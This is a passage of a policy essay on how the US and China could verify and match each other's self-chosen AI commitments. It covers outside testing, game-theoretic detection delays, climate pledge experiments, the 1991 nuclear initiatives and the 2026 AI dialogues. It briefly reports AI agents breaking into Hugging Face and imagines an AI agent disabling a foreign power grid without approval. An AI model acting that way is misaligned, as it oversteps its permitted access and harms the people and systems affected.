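Some tests need deeper access, for instance to examine the mechanisms inside a model. Confidential computing may help. The model and the test run inside a protected part of a computer, designed to release only the results both sides have agreed on. This keeps the test questions from the developer and the model's weights from the tester. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a pilot by OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic.

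That pilot is encouraging, but it took place between organisations in friendly countries. A Chinese company asked to put its weights into a protected computer would want to know who designed the chip and whether the American government could get in. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as a promising subject for joint research between rivals. If both sides helped to design a tool and could take it apart, each would have better reasons to trust it, though they would have to avoid giving away sensitive information in the process.

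The largest data centres are already hard to hide, though their locations might seem as sensitive as those of military bases. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites containing about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has also traced more than three-quarters of the chips to their owners. A state would reveal little by listing sites that anyone can already find.

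A state would give away much more by showing what its chips are doing. The same data centre might train a chatbot, run a bank's fraud checks and analyse military intelligence, so an inspector looking for undeclared training could learn about all of them. This makes AI harder to inspect than a weapon that has only one use and is made in its own factory. A monitoring device that reported only whether a large training run was under way would reveal less, but the state would have to trust that the device reported nothing else, and its rival would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it.

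States could also use neutral inspectors, from an international body or an accredited private firm, who would examine the evidence and tell other governments only whether a state had kept its commitment. Lee and Hedlin recommend that an industry body or government agency choose and pay the auditors of American AI companies, so that the auditors do not depend on the firms they examine. International inspectors would need a similar safeguard against dependence on governments. But a neutral inspector can still leak secrets or work for an intelligence agency, and few people with the necessary skills have no ties to either the American or the Chinese AI industry.

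Some of the information is probably less sensitive than governments assume. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, writers from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argue that most frontier companies in both countries already understand the general technical measures of AI progress, so publishing them would be unlikely to change the balance between the two. The argument does not apply to model weights or military uses, but many commitments could rely on less sensitive information like these measures.

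Self-chosen commitments have an advantage here, because each state can limit its promise to what it is willing to let others check. A state might exclude military data centres and offer good evidence about commercial ones. Its partners would learn nothing about the military ones, but a promise to test commercial models before release could still be useful to them.

### Outside testing, from wording to evidence

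Suppose a government writes, "From 1 January 2027, no developer in our territory may release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until an outside body has tested it." Another state can check that the rule exists in a few minutes, but the rest of the sentence contains at least five further claims.

| Words in the commitment | Claim to check | Evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP" | These four models crossed the threshold and no others did | Training records, lists of data centres, satellite images | The regulator; other states only roughly |
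| "an outside body" | The tester does not depend on the developer | Contracts, and rules on who chooses and pays the tester | Anyone, if the government publishes them |
| "has tested" | The tester ran these tests with this much time and access | A signed report and the test protocol | Other experts, by repeating some of the tests |
| "until" | The tests ended before the release | A dated report and the release announcement | Anyone |
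| "it" | The released model is the one that the tester examined | Matching hashes | The regulator; anyone, if the weights are public |

Suppose a developer trains a model called M. When training ends, the developer records the compute used and sends the figure to the regulator, which compares it with the number of chips at the site and the weeks they ran. The regulator chooses a tester from an approved list. The tester records M's hash, works for three weeks, and signs a report that lists the hash, the dates, the kinds of risk tested for and the test conditions. At release, the regulator calculates the hash of the released model and publishes whether it matches the one in the tester's report. The government's yearly report then needs only one line on M, and reviewers can see the evidence behind it.

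A reviewer could confirm most of this without seeing M's weights or learning anything useful to an attacker. The first entry is the hardest to check because it includes the claim that no fifth model exists. The last is also hard to check if the model stays on the company's own servers, since a foreign reviewer would have to trust the regulator's account of what was running there. And if the developer keeps changing M after release, the hash will stop matching within weeks, so the commitment would have to specify which changes require a new test.

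The promise also does not say what happens if the test result is bad. The developer could test M, learn that it gives real help to attackers, and release it anyway without breaking the promise. All five claims would be true, and a reviewer would have to give the government full marks. The government could prevent this by barring the release of any model that fails, but it would then have to define failure. It could instead require the regulator to publish a reason for each decision to allow a release, so that other states could at least see how the government responds to bad results.

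Repeating the tests would be the most convincing check, since another state could then rely on its own results. Any competent institute can do this without permission if a model's weights are public. Many leading Chinese models have public weights, so American and British testers can examine them directly. Chinese testers have a harder time examining American models because, as MacCarthy notes, American companies officially bar Chinese users from them. He also reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. This might well make those models harder to misuse, but foreign testers would lose one of the few checks that currently need no cooperation from Beijing.

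## When one state's commitment gives another reason to match it

A government that can check a rival's report still has to decide whether to match the rival's restraint, carry on as before, or take the chance to get ahead. Supporters of self-chosen commitments hope that states will match each other, and that the prospect of losing a partner's restraint will deter each of them from cheating.

### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

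No common government enforces promises between states, so their cooperation has to be consistent with sovereignty and self-help, as Keohane (1986) puts it in *Reciprocity in international relations*. Reciprocity meets this requirement, but the word has two meanings.

In specific reciprocity, as Keohane defines it, particular partners exchange things of equivalent value. The United States might give outside testers 30 days with each new frontier model on the understanding that China does the same, and stop if China stopped. In diffuse reciprocity, a state keeps to a standard that a group accepts and trusts the others to generally do the same, without tracking what each one gives in return. A government that warns its neighbours of a disease outbreak does not usually expect a warning of equal value from each one.

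Specific reciprocity gives a state a stronger reason to keep its promise, because a particular partner will respond to a breach. But the partners need a way to judge whether their commitments are equivalent, and there is no agreed measure for AI commitments. Diffuse reciprocity requires only a rough sense that everyone is contributing, so it suits incident reporting among many states. It is poorly suited to limits on development, because a state that fears one rival is little reassured when other states behave well.

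A conditional commitment makes specific reciprocity explicit by binding a state only if named other states do something comparable. In 1997, for example, the US Senate resolved that the country should not sign a climate agreement unless the agreement also set scheduled commitments for developing countries (Tingley and Tomz, *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, 2013).

Carelessly set conditions can leave neither state obliged to act. If State A promises to test its models once State B does, and State B promises the same in return, both can keep their word by never testing. One of them has to go first, and *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* points out that the party that moves first risks exploitation and must therefore trust the other. A common starting date avoids this, as does moving in small steps. Someone also has to judge whether the condition has been met,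 and a state that judges this for itself can abandon its commitment whenever it likes.

### Five premises

The argument that one state's commitment gives another a reason to match it has five premises:

1. Each state prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing.
2. Each can tell what the other has promised.
3. Each can tell whether the other has done it.
4. Each can answer a breach in time for the answer to matter.
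5. Their answers do not destroy cooperation by mistake.

If all these conditions hold, a state that breaks its promise can expect to lose something it values, so it has a reason to keep the promise.

A government may well prefer an AI race if it expects to win or if its leaders think the dangers are exaggerated. Better reports would not change this, because such a government would be happy to see the agreement collapse. But its preference may depend on the kind of restraint. Officials who would reject any limit on development might still want both countries to report serious incidents, since foreign accidents can harm them too. Leaders who hope to win also cannot be sure they will. It therefore seems plausible that governments would prefer mutual commitments to reporting and testing, but much less certain that they would prefer a mutual halt in development.

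If two states write their commitments in a common format, each can see what the other has promised, though they may still dispute whose promise is worth more. They could limit such disputes by agreeing in advance on a short list of acts that count as a breach, such as releasing a model before the promised test. Each would still accept the bargain only if it considered it roughly fair.

It is harder to tell whether a partner has kept its promise, because reviewers may have no chance of finding an undeclared model. This is a very serious objection to relying on a halt in development that no one could secretly break, but a weaker objection to promises about public acts. Anyone can see a release, and a company that released a model without the promised test would have to explain the missing report. A state also does not need to catch every breach, as long as the chance of noticing one soon enough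 makes breaking the promise too risky.

### How quickly a partner has to notice

Game theorists often study this problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking its promise whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both break than if both keep. Suppose that two states choose every month whether to keep a promise of restraint, with these payoffs:

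| | State B keeps | State B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| State A keeps | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| State A breaks | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Each state values a payoff next month at 0.9 times the same payoff today. This discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the race will end before the payoff arrives. Both states start by keeping their promises, but if either notices that the other has broken its promise, it permanently stops keeping its own.

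A state that always keeps its promise gets 3 a month, which is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 today. If it breaks its promise and its partner notices after k months, it gets 5 a month until then and 1 a month afterwards, which is worth 50 − 40 × 0.9^k today. Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if this second value is no more than 30, so 0.9^k must be at least 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48, the partner has to notice within six months.

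| Partner notices after | 0.9^k | Value of breaking | Value of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.90 | 14.0 | 30 |
| 6 months | 0.53 | 28.7 | 30 |
| 7 months | 0.48 | 30.9 | 30 |
| 12 months | 0.28 | 38.7 | 30 |
| 24 months | 0.08 | 46.8 | 30 |

A partner that relied on a report every two years, as under the Paris climate agreement, would respond far too slowly. Even yearly reports would not be enough on their own.

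A larger prize for breaking a commitment makes the problem worse. Suppose a state that breaks its commitment while its partner keeps its own gets 21 instead of 5, perhaps because a lead in AI brings a large military advantage. Keeping the commitment is then the better choice only if 0.9^k is at least 0.9, so the partner has to notice a breach within one month. In general, 0.9^k must be at least (prize − 3) ÷ (prize − 1).

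The answer also depends heavily on how much the states value the future:

| Monthly discount factor | Value today of a payoff of 1 in a year | Longest delay if the prize is 5 | Longest delay if the prize is 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.28 | 6 months | 1 month |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 13 months | 2 months |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 68 months | 10 months |

A factor of 0.9 would be extreme for most government policy. It makes more sense for leaders who think someone could win the race within a year or two. Anyone who expects AI to develop over decades has less reason to worry about slow reports, at least when the prize is small.

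At the original payoffs, a one-in-nine chance each month that the partner notices a breach is enough to make keeping the commitment worthwhile, even though a breach would then last nine months on average. If the prize for a breach is 21, the partner has to be certain of noticing it within a month.

States that cannot detect cheating sooner could try to reduce the prize for it. If a state can resume its own work quickly, its rival gains less from a head start. Cutting the prize from 5 to 4 would extend the longest acceptable delay in detection from six months to ten. However, keeping a team and a data centre ready to resume might look to the other side like preparation for cheating.

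The example leaves out a lot by assuming only two states, which face identical payoffs that never change and don't know when the game will end. If both knew which month was the last, each would break its commitment that month because the other could not retaliate afterwards. Each would then have no reason to keep its commitment in the month before, and so on back to the start. The example also assumes that a state will carry out its threat, even though doing so means losing the chance to repair the relationship.

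The fixed payoffs are probably the least realistic part. If a breach gave one state a decisive lead, the game would end before the other could respond. But if a dangerous model would mainly harm the country that built it, the payoff for breaking a promise might be less than 3. Neither state would then be tempted to break its promise while the other kept its own, so they would mostly need reassurance about each other's plans.

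### False alarms

Two AI safety institutes can score the same model very differently, so a government could easily accuse a partner that had done nothing wrong. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that one of the two states makes this mistake, the chance of at least one false accusation is about 46 percent over one year (1 − 0.95¹²) and about 71 percent over two.

If states respond to every apparent breach by permanently abandoning their own commitments, one mistake ends their cooperation. Keeping a commitment is then worth about 24 instead of 30, because each state must expect the agreement to collapse. Each state also has less to lose by breaking its commitment first, so the longest acceptable delay falls from six months to four.

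States could ask for an explanation before they respond, and withdraw their restraint only for a limited time. If a state notices a breach within a month, withdrawing for two months is enough to deter it. The other state gains 2 by breaking its commitment once, then loses 2 in each of the next two months, a combined loss worth about 3.4 today. After a false alarm, both states lose only two months of cooperation, and keeping the commitment is worth about 28.

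Slow detection makes such forgiveness much harder. If a state takes six months to notice a breach, it has to withdraw for 21 months to make a breach unprofitable, and a false alarm would lead to an equally long withdrawal. Faster reporting would therefore deter breaches and allow milder responses to suspected ones.

### Pledge and review in the laboratory

The states in the example care only about their own payoffs. People often cooperate more than such states would, so economists have tested similar situations with volunteers playing for real money.

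In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had 195 German students play a game in groups of five. Each student had five chips worth 10 cents and 15 worth €1, and could keep or contribute them. Every contributed chip paid each group member 5 cents. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Each further chip cut the chance of this loss by two percentage points. Beyond the fiftieth chip, contributing a €1 chip therefore returned an average of 45 cents to the contributor and €2.25 to the whole group.

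The students chose a group target, made nonbinding individual pledges, and contributed in two stages. Some groups had no review. In the others, students graded one another after the pledges, between the two stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Review raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. Grading at the end worked best, with contributions 19 percent higher than without review and the average chance of the €20 loss down from 84 to 62 percent. But the difference in contributions was not statistically significant at the usual level (P = 0.112). If review had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about 11 percent of the time.

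A few uncooperative players could undermine a group's cooperation. The six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer averaged 1.66 members who gave at most five chips in the first stage, compared with 0.09 in the 11 best groups. Other members saw this and gave less in the second stage. This form of reciprocity hurt cooperative members as well as the free riders.

The students also graded themselves more generously than their peers did. On a scale from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), players in the final review gave themselves an average of 2.4 and received an average of 3.6 from their peers. Governments would probably show a similar bias, with more at stake. They would also have less reliable information than the students, who could see exactly what everyone else had contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg found no evidence that review harmed cooperation, and recommended combining it with other measures.

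### "I will if you will"

MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) went further in *How to design climate negotiations*, arguing that individual commitments and reviews would not prevent free-riding, and that countries should negotiate a common commitment on the principle "I will if you will".

A game that appears in *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea. Ten players have $10 each and pledge some of it to a common pot. A referee doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each dollar contributed returns only 20 cents to the person who gave it. If everyone pays what they pledged, a selfish player pledges nothing. If everyone instead pays only the amount of the lowest pledge, pledging $10 is safe, because nobody has to pay more than anyone else. If all ten do so, each ends up with $20.

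Every player pays the lowest amount that anyone pledges, so one reluctant player can keep everyone's payment low. If nine players pledge $10 and one pledges $1, all ten pay $1 and finish with $11 each. Both versions of the game also have a referee who makes the players pay, but states have no such referee.

Cramton and colleagues want countries to apply the principle to a minimum carbon price. AI policy has no equivalent number for a whole commitment, but there might be one for parts of a commitment. For example, governments could each propose how many days outside testers should have with a model before release. If the United States proposed 30 days and China proposed 14, both would have to allow 14. The United States could propose the number it wanted without fear of having to do more than China. The two governments would still have to agree on what access testers had, because the number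 of days would mean little otherwise.

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) tested the principle on 500 people in Munich. Participants played in groups of four, with new partners in each of five rounds, and decided how much to invest in a shared project. In the main versions, they had different amounts of money and benefited from the project to different degrees.

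Some groups negotiated individual commitments, with each player choosing a personal minimum. Others tried to agree on a package that set a separate amount for each player and needed everyone's consent. In the remaining groups, each player proposed a common minimum, and the lowest proposal applied to everyone. Some players had to honour their commitments, while others could ignore them without penalty.

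| Percent of the best level for the group | Individual | Tailored package | Uniform minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised, when promises were binding | 40 | 33 | 73 |
| Invested, when promises were binding | 45 | 48 | 83 |
| Promised, when promises were not binding | 65 | 25 | 78 |
| Invested, when promises were not binding | 34 | 34 | 52 |

The uniform minimum did best in both settings. In the binding negotiations, 82 percent of players joined, almost the same as the 83 percent for individual commitments, so higher participation does not explain its advantage. Only 43 percent of negotiations over a binding tailored package produced an agreement.

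When players made individual commitments that nothing forced them to keep, they promised 65 percent of the best level and invested 34 percent. When the commitments were binding, they promised less and invested more. Pledge and review could therefore produce impressive voluntary pledges but deliver less than a scheme with modest pledges that states had to keep.

Schmidt and Ockenfels caution that the experiment does not show that changing the style of negotiation would automatically increase cooperation between countries. In a version with four identical players, tailored packages did about as well as the uniform minimum, at 58 and 57 percent, while individual commitments reached 41 percent. A uniform rule seems to help mainly because it gives unequal parties something simple to agree on. The United States and China are unequal in many ways, but what their simple rule would be is less clear.

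### What approval adds to a pledge

The way governments bargain may also affect the pledges they choose for themselves. *Pledge-and-review bargaining* (Harstad, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which each party proposes only its own contribution, and then all parties must approve the whole set. A party that offers too little risks having the others refuse, which would delay the agreement. If it knew exactly how much delay the others would tolerate, it could offer the least they would accept. Because it does not know, it has a reason to offer more.

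In the model with two parties, each party's pledge maximises (own gain) × (other's gain)^w, where w measures how much the other party's interests count. This weight rises with uncertainty about how much delay the parties will tolerate, and falls when the shocks to their tolerance are more closely correlated. Because the weights differ between pledges, the parties generally miss some outcome that would have been better for all of them.

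This gives states a reason to require approval of one another's opening commitments instead of just registering them. Even without a common standard, a government could refuse to start until its partner offered more. But any state could then block the scheme, so it would lose some of the ease of joining that makes self-chosen commitments attractive. In a related model of climate policy, Harstad's *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining: from Kyoto to Paris* (2023) finds that the choice of procedure influences not only the size of the pledges but also how many countries take part and how much they invest in technology.

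### Whether voters would support an answer in kind

A government cannot credibly threaten to withdraw its restraint if its own voters would oppose the withdrawal. Tingley and Tomz examined polls from 26 countries and found little enthusiasm for such threats in climate policy. In a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries, an average of 79 percent thought their side should do as much as it could even if others did less. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, 86 percent wanted action whether or not other governments reached an agreement.

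They also surveyed 708 American adults online. On a scale from −100 for a large increase in American fossil fuel use to 100 for a large cut, the average answer was 53 if other countries kept their use steady. It rose to 64 if others made small cuts and above 70 if they made large ones. It did not fall if other countries used more, so respondents were, on average, willing to match other countries' cuts but not their increases.

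Respondents were more willing to punish a country through trade or public criticism than by having the United States use more fossil fuel. Half of them read about a country that had said it would cut its fossil fuel use and then greatly increased it. Only 3 percent of this group wanted the United States to use more fossil fuel in response, but 37 percent wanted to cut off trade and 48 percent wanted public criticism. The other half read that the country had made the promise in a treaty, and support was higher, at 51 percent for cutting off trade and 59 percent for criticism. Sanctions might therefore be somewhat harder to use in defense of a self-chosen commitment outside a treaty. The sample contained about twice as many Democrats as Republicans, though the main responses to foreign emissions were similar in both parties.

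Conditional promises may also do little to persuade foreigners. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten countries with high emissions. Only unconditional pledges increased public support in other countries for ambitious policy. Conditional pledges seemed better suited to winning support at home. A government that wants others to follow might therefore do best to make its first step unconditional and attach conditions to the next.

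### From climate policy to a race between a few rivals

Climate research may understate how well reciprocity could work in AI. Barrett and Dannenberg note that the incentive to free-ride generally grows with group size. Only a few countries build frontier models. Two rivals can watch each other more closely than 190 countries can, and neither can assume that someone else will respond to a breach.

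The threat to withdraw is also more believable for AI than for climate. A country that burns more coal to punish a polluter makes the climate worse for itself, while one that resumes AI development may gain money and military power. Voters who reject retaliation over emissions might therefore accept it in an AI race. There is no good evidence on whether they would, and Tingley and Tomz left security questions such as arms control to future research.

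However, misplaced trust could do much more harm between states. A player in Munich who trusted the wrong people lost a few euros and met a new group in the next round. If a state permanently lost its position in AI, its payoff for keeping its commitment in the repeated game would be far below 0, and there might be no later rounds. The experimental results are therefore a better guide to incident reporting or short testing periods than to limits on development.

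### Two promises by companies

AI companies face some of the same incentives, and in 2026 two of them made promises that took account of their competitors. In February, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause development with a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

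This condition keeps Anthropic from having to pause while a rival overtakes it, but it depends on the rival's progress, not its restraint. If OpenAI paused, Anthropic would not have to pause too unless it had a significant lead, which OpenAI's pause might eventually give it. If every developer adopted the same condition, none would have to pause while they were close together, which is probably when they would be most tempted to cut corners. A reciprocal clause would instead commit Anthropic to pausing if named competitors did.

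In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to his proposal for embedded evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This fits the finding that unconditional pledges win more support from others, although OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as the pressure it faced after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The two companies could still mean different things by an embedded evaluator. For instance, one might give evaluators the same access as employees, while the other might only arrange regular visits.

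Amodei also called for the industry to coordinate the pace of AI development and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic was willing to go first on outside evaluation, which probably loses it little ground to competitors, but it did not promise to slow down alone. Slowing down could make it lose its position, so it wanted others to slow down too.

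## Matching steps between states in practice

Rival governments have matched each other's restraint before. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union did so within eight days, without a treaty or inspectors. The United States and China have begun to exchange promises about AI, so far mostly promises to talk. Governments can also reward each other's rules with market access, as they already do in aviation and data protection.

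### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy or withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for use on a battlefield or at sea. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the American cuts depend on its answer. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied on 5 October with a similar list. The following January, Bush and Boris Yeltsin, by then the leader of an independent Russia, announced further cuts a day apart. By comparison, the START treaty on long-range weapons, which Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, took nine years to negotiate and more than three more to enter into force.

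| | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground missiles | Destroy all | Destroy all, and nuclear mines too |
| Tactical weapons on ships and attack submarines | Withdraw all, destroy many, store the rest | Withdraw all, destroy some, store the rest |
| Warheads for air-defence missiles | No pledge | Withdraw to central stores, destroy some |
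| Long-range bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert |
| Long-range land-based missiles | Take 450 off alert | Take 503 off alert |
| Nuclear tests | No pledge | Stop for one year |

The two lists were easy to compare because Gorbachev wrote his as an answer to Bush's and used nearly the same categories, and because the main promises were to destroy or withdraw all weapons of a certain kind. Such a promise can be checked without knowing how many weapons there were at the start, since a single leftover weapon shows that it hasn't been kept.

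Yeltsin's additions were harder to judge. He promised to destroy a third of Russia's tactical naval warheads and half of those for air-defence missiles and tactical aircraft, but Russia never published how many of each it had. Outside estimates of the whole Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 warheads to nearly 22,000. When Russia later said it had cut the arsenal by three-quarters, anywhere from about 3,000 to 5,500 warheads could have remained.

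Gorbachev also offered to destroy all tactical naval weapons, and to move the bombs and missiles of tactical aircraft into central storage, if the United States did the same. Washington accepted neither offer because it wanted to keep its nuclear bombs in Europe. So both sides made only the cuts they were willing to make without an agreement.

Neither side gave the other a right to check. Satellites could show whether bombers were standing ready on a runway, but not how many artillery shells were in a bunker. Ukraine had more opportunity to check than the United States did, because many of the weapons were on Ukrainian territory when it became independent. In March 1992 it stopped sending them to Russia, partly because it had no assurance that Russia would destroy them. It resumed the transfers after Russia agreed to let Ukrainian observers watch the dismantling, and the last of the weapons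 left in May.

The United States had brought its ground-launched and naval tactical nuclear weapons home by July 1992, and it dismantled the last of the artillery shells in 2003. Russia told other governments in 2000 that its ships no longer carried tactical weapons and that it had almost finished destroying the warheads for its short-range ground missiles, artillery and mines. In 2004 an American official, Stephen Rademaker, said publicly that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry replied that it had carried out practically all of the cuts, and that they were gestures of goodwill, not obligations. By 2020 the State Department had concluded that Russia was not keeping all its pledges. Some Russian missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so observers cannot tell which kind a missile carries just by seeing it.

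The initiatives still removed thousands of weapons, probably because neither government lost much by keeping its word. Once Germany had reunited and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, American artillery shells in Germany had no plausible targets. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, both governments also feared that Moscow would lose control of warheads scattered across the Soviet republics. They had little reason to cheat and mainly needed reassurance about each other's plans. States might match each other's reporting of AI incidents for similar reasons. The initiatives are much weaker evidence that states would match a limit on AI development, since each side kept the weapons it valued most.

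### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the North American department of China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side, technical agencies supported it, and Beijing seemed to see the talks largely as a way to stabilise relations. One government may therefore count a meeting as a safety measure while the other treats it as ordinary diplomacy.

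That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the words came from the White House and that an official Chinese summary echoed them. The two promises are very comparable because both governments put nearly the same undertaking in writing and it covers a single decision. But neither government can inspect the other's command system. The statement would also still allow an AI system to detect an apparent attack, recommend a response and give a president four minutes to accept it.

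After the Geneva talks of May 2024, the United States and China went more than two years without another official dialogue on AI (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). They agreed to start one when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The details came in September, when Xi visited Washington. Each government published its own account. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American one, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) gives the Chinese one.

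| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and kept its own term. The two terms presumably mean the same thing for now, but many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which do not yet exist. A future American official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing break-in could argue that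 it was not an "SI incident" because an ordinary AI agent had caused it.

Even with identical wording, the two governments would have promised little that anyone could compare, because neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Public statements also did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

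American officials knew this work remained. A few days before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted to discuss protocols so that both sides could agree on the leading dangers. His examples, reported in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, were uncontrollable agents and hackers who do not work for a state. Without an agreed list of dangers, China could say nothing about the theft of a model's weights and believe it had kept its promise, and the United States could regard that silence as a breach.

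The leaders also described their aims differently. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. A month later, his foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump had told the United Nations in September that he rejected global control of AI.

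### What came of the November summit

On 10 November 2026 Bessent gave the fullest account so far of what the dialogue might do. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

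If officials exchanged test methods, each government could better interpret the other's reports. But Bessent was describing an expectation, and he did not say that either country would have to run tests. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen nine days later is more general. Xi asked for closer communication and coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026).

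Competition continued throughout. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips via computing power rented abroad, a move that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two governments had matched each other in agreeing to talk and set up a channel, but neither had promised to slow or limit anything.

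The summit's most substantial commitment became public only on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. According to VOA, the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems.

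Even the American accounts of the summit were inconsistent. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same day in which Trump said that both leaders wanted regulations. He may have meant different kinds of regulation, but a foreign official could not tell which.

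### Why an unwritten promise is hard to compare

In one interview, Bessent described the military agreement in three similar ways that would permit different things if they were written as rules. He said that humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

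| Invented case | Humans involved in any decision | AI not autonomous in major actions | No major operation launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's AI shoots down an incoming missile by itself | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| A general orders an air campaign, and AI chooses and strikes each target | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
| An officer has 20 seconds to approve each strike that AI recommends | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
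| An AI agent disables a foreign power grid without anyone's approval | Forbidden | Forbidden if "major" | Forbidden if "major" |

The 2024 statement would not cover these cases, since none involves nuclear weapons. Xi's phrase about human control could cover all of them or none. If the United States adopted the third wording and China the first, China would have accepted a far stricter rule, but both could say they were carrying out the same agreement. Either could also move to a looser reading later without having to admit a change, because there is no text to compare it with.

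The third case is troubling because every version allows it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must remain with people. An officer with 20 seconds to decide might approve nearly every recommendation. Liao also said there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and governments would need such scenarios to write good definitions.

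Most of the ten fields in the common format would be blank for this undertaking. It has no starting date, no exceptions and no definition of "major" or "involved". Neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The presidents may have settled more in private, and a private understanding can still influence how they behave in a crisis. But other officials cannot easily apply a rule they have not seen, and the next president may not feel bound by it.

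Each government could help on its own by publishing its rule. The American military's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is vague but at least public. If China published an equivalent, outsiders could compare the definitions and exceptions line by line, though they still could not see whether soldiers followed the rules. Shih and colleagues' advice to turn broad goals into checkable claims would help here too. An investigator could later check a claim like "a named officer approves each strike on a crewed ship, and the system records the approval," but not one like "humans remain in control."

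A fourth Trump–Xi meeting was expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, so the two governments may still put more in writing. A short joint list of reportable incidents would probably be the easiest first step, because neither government would have to reveal how its weapons work.

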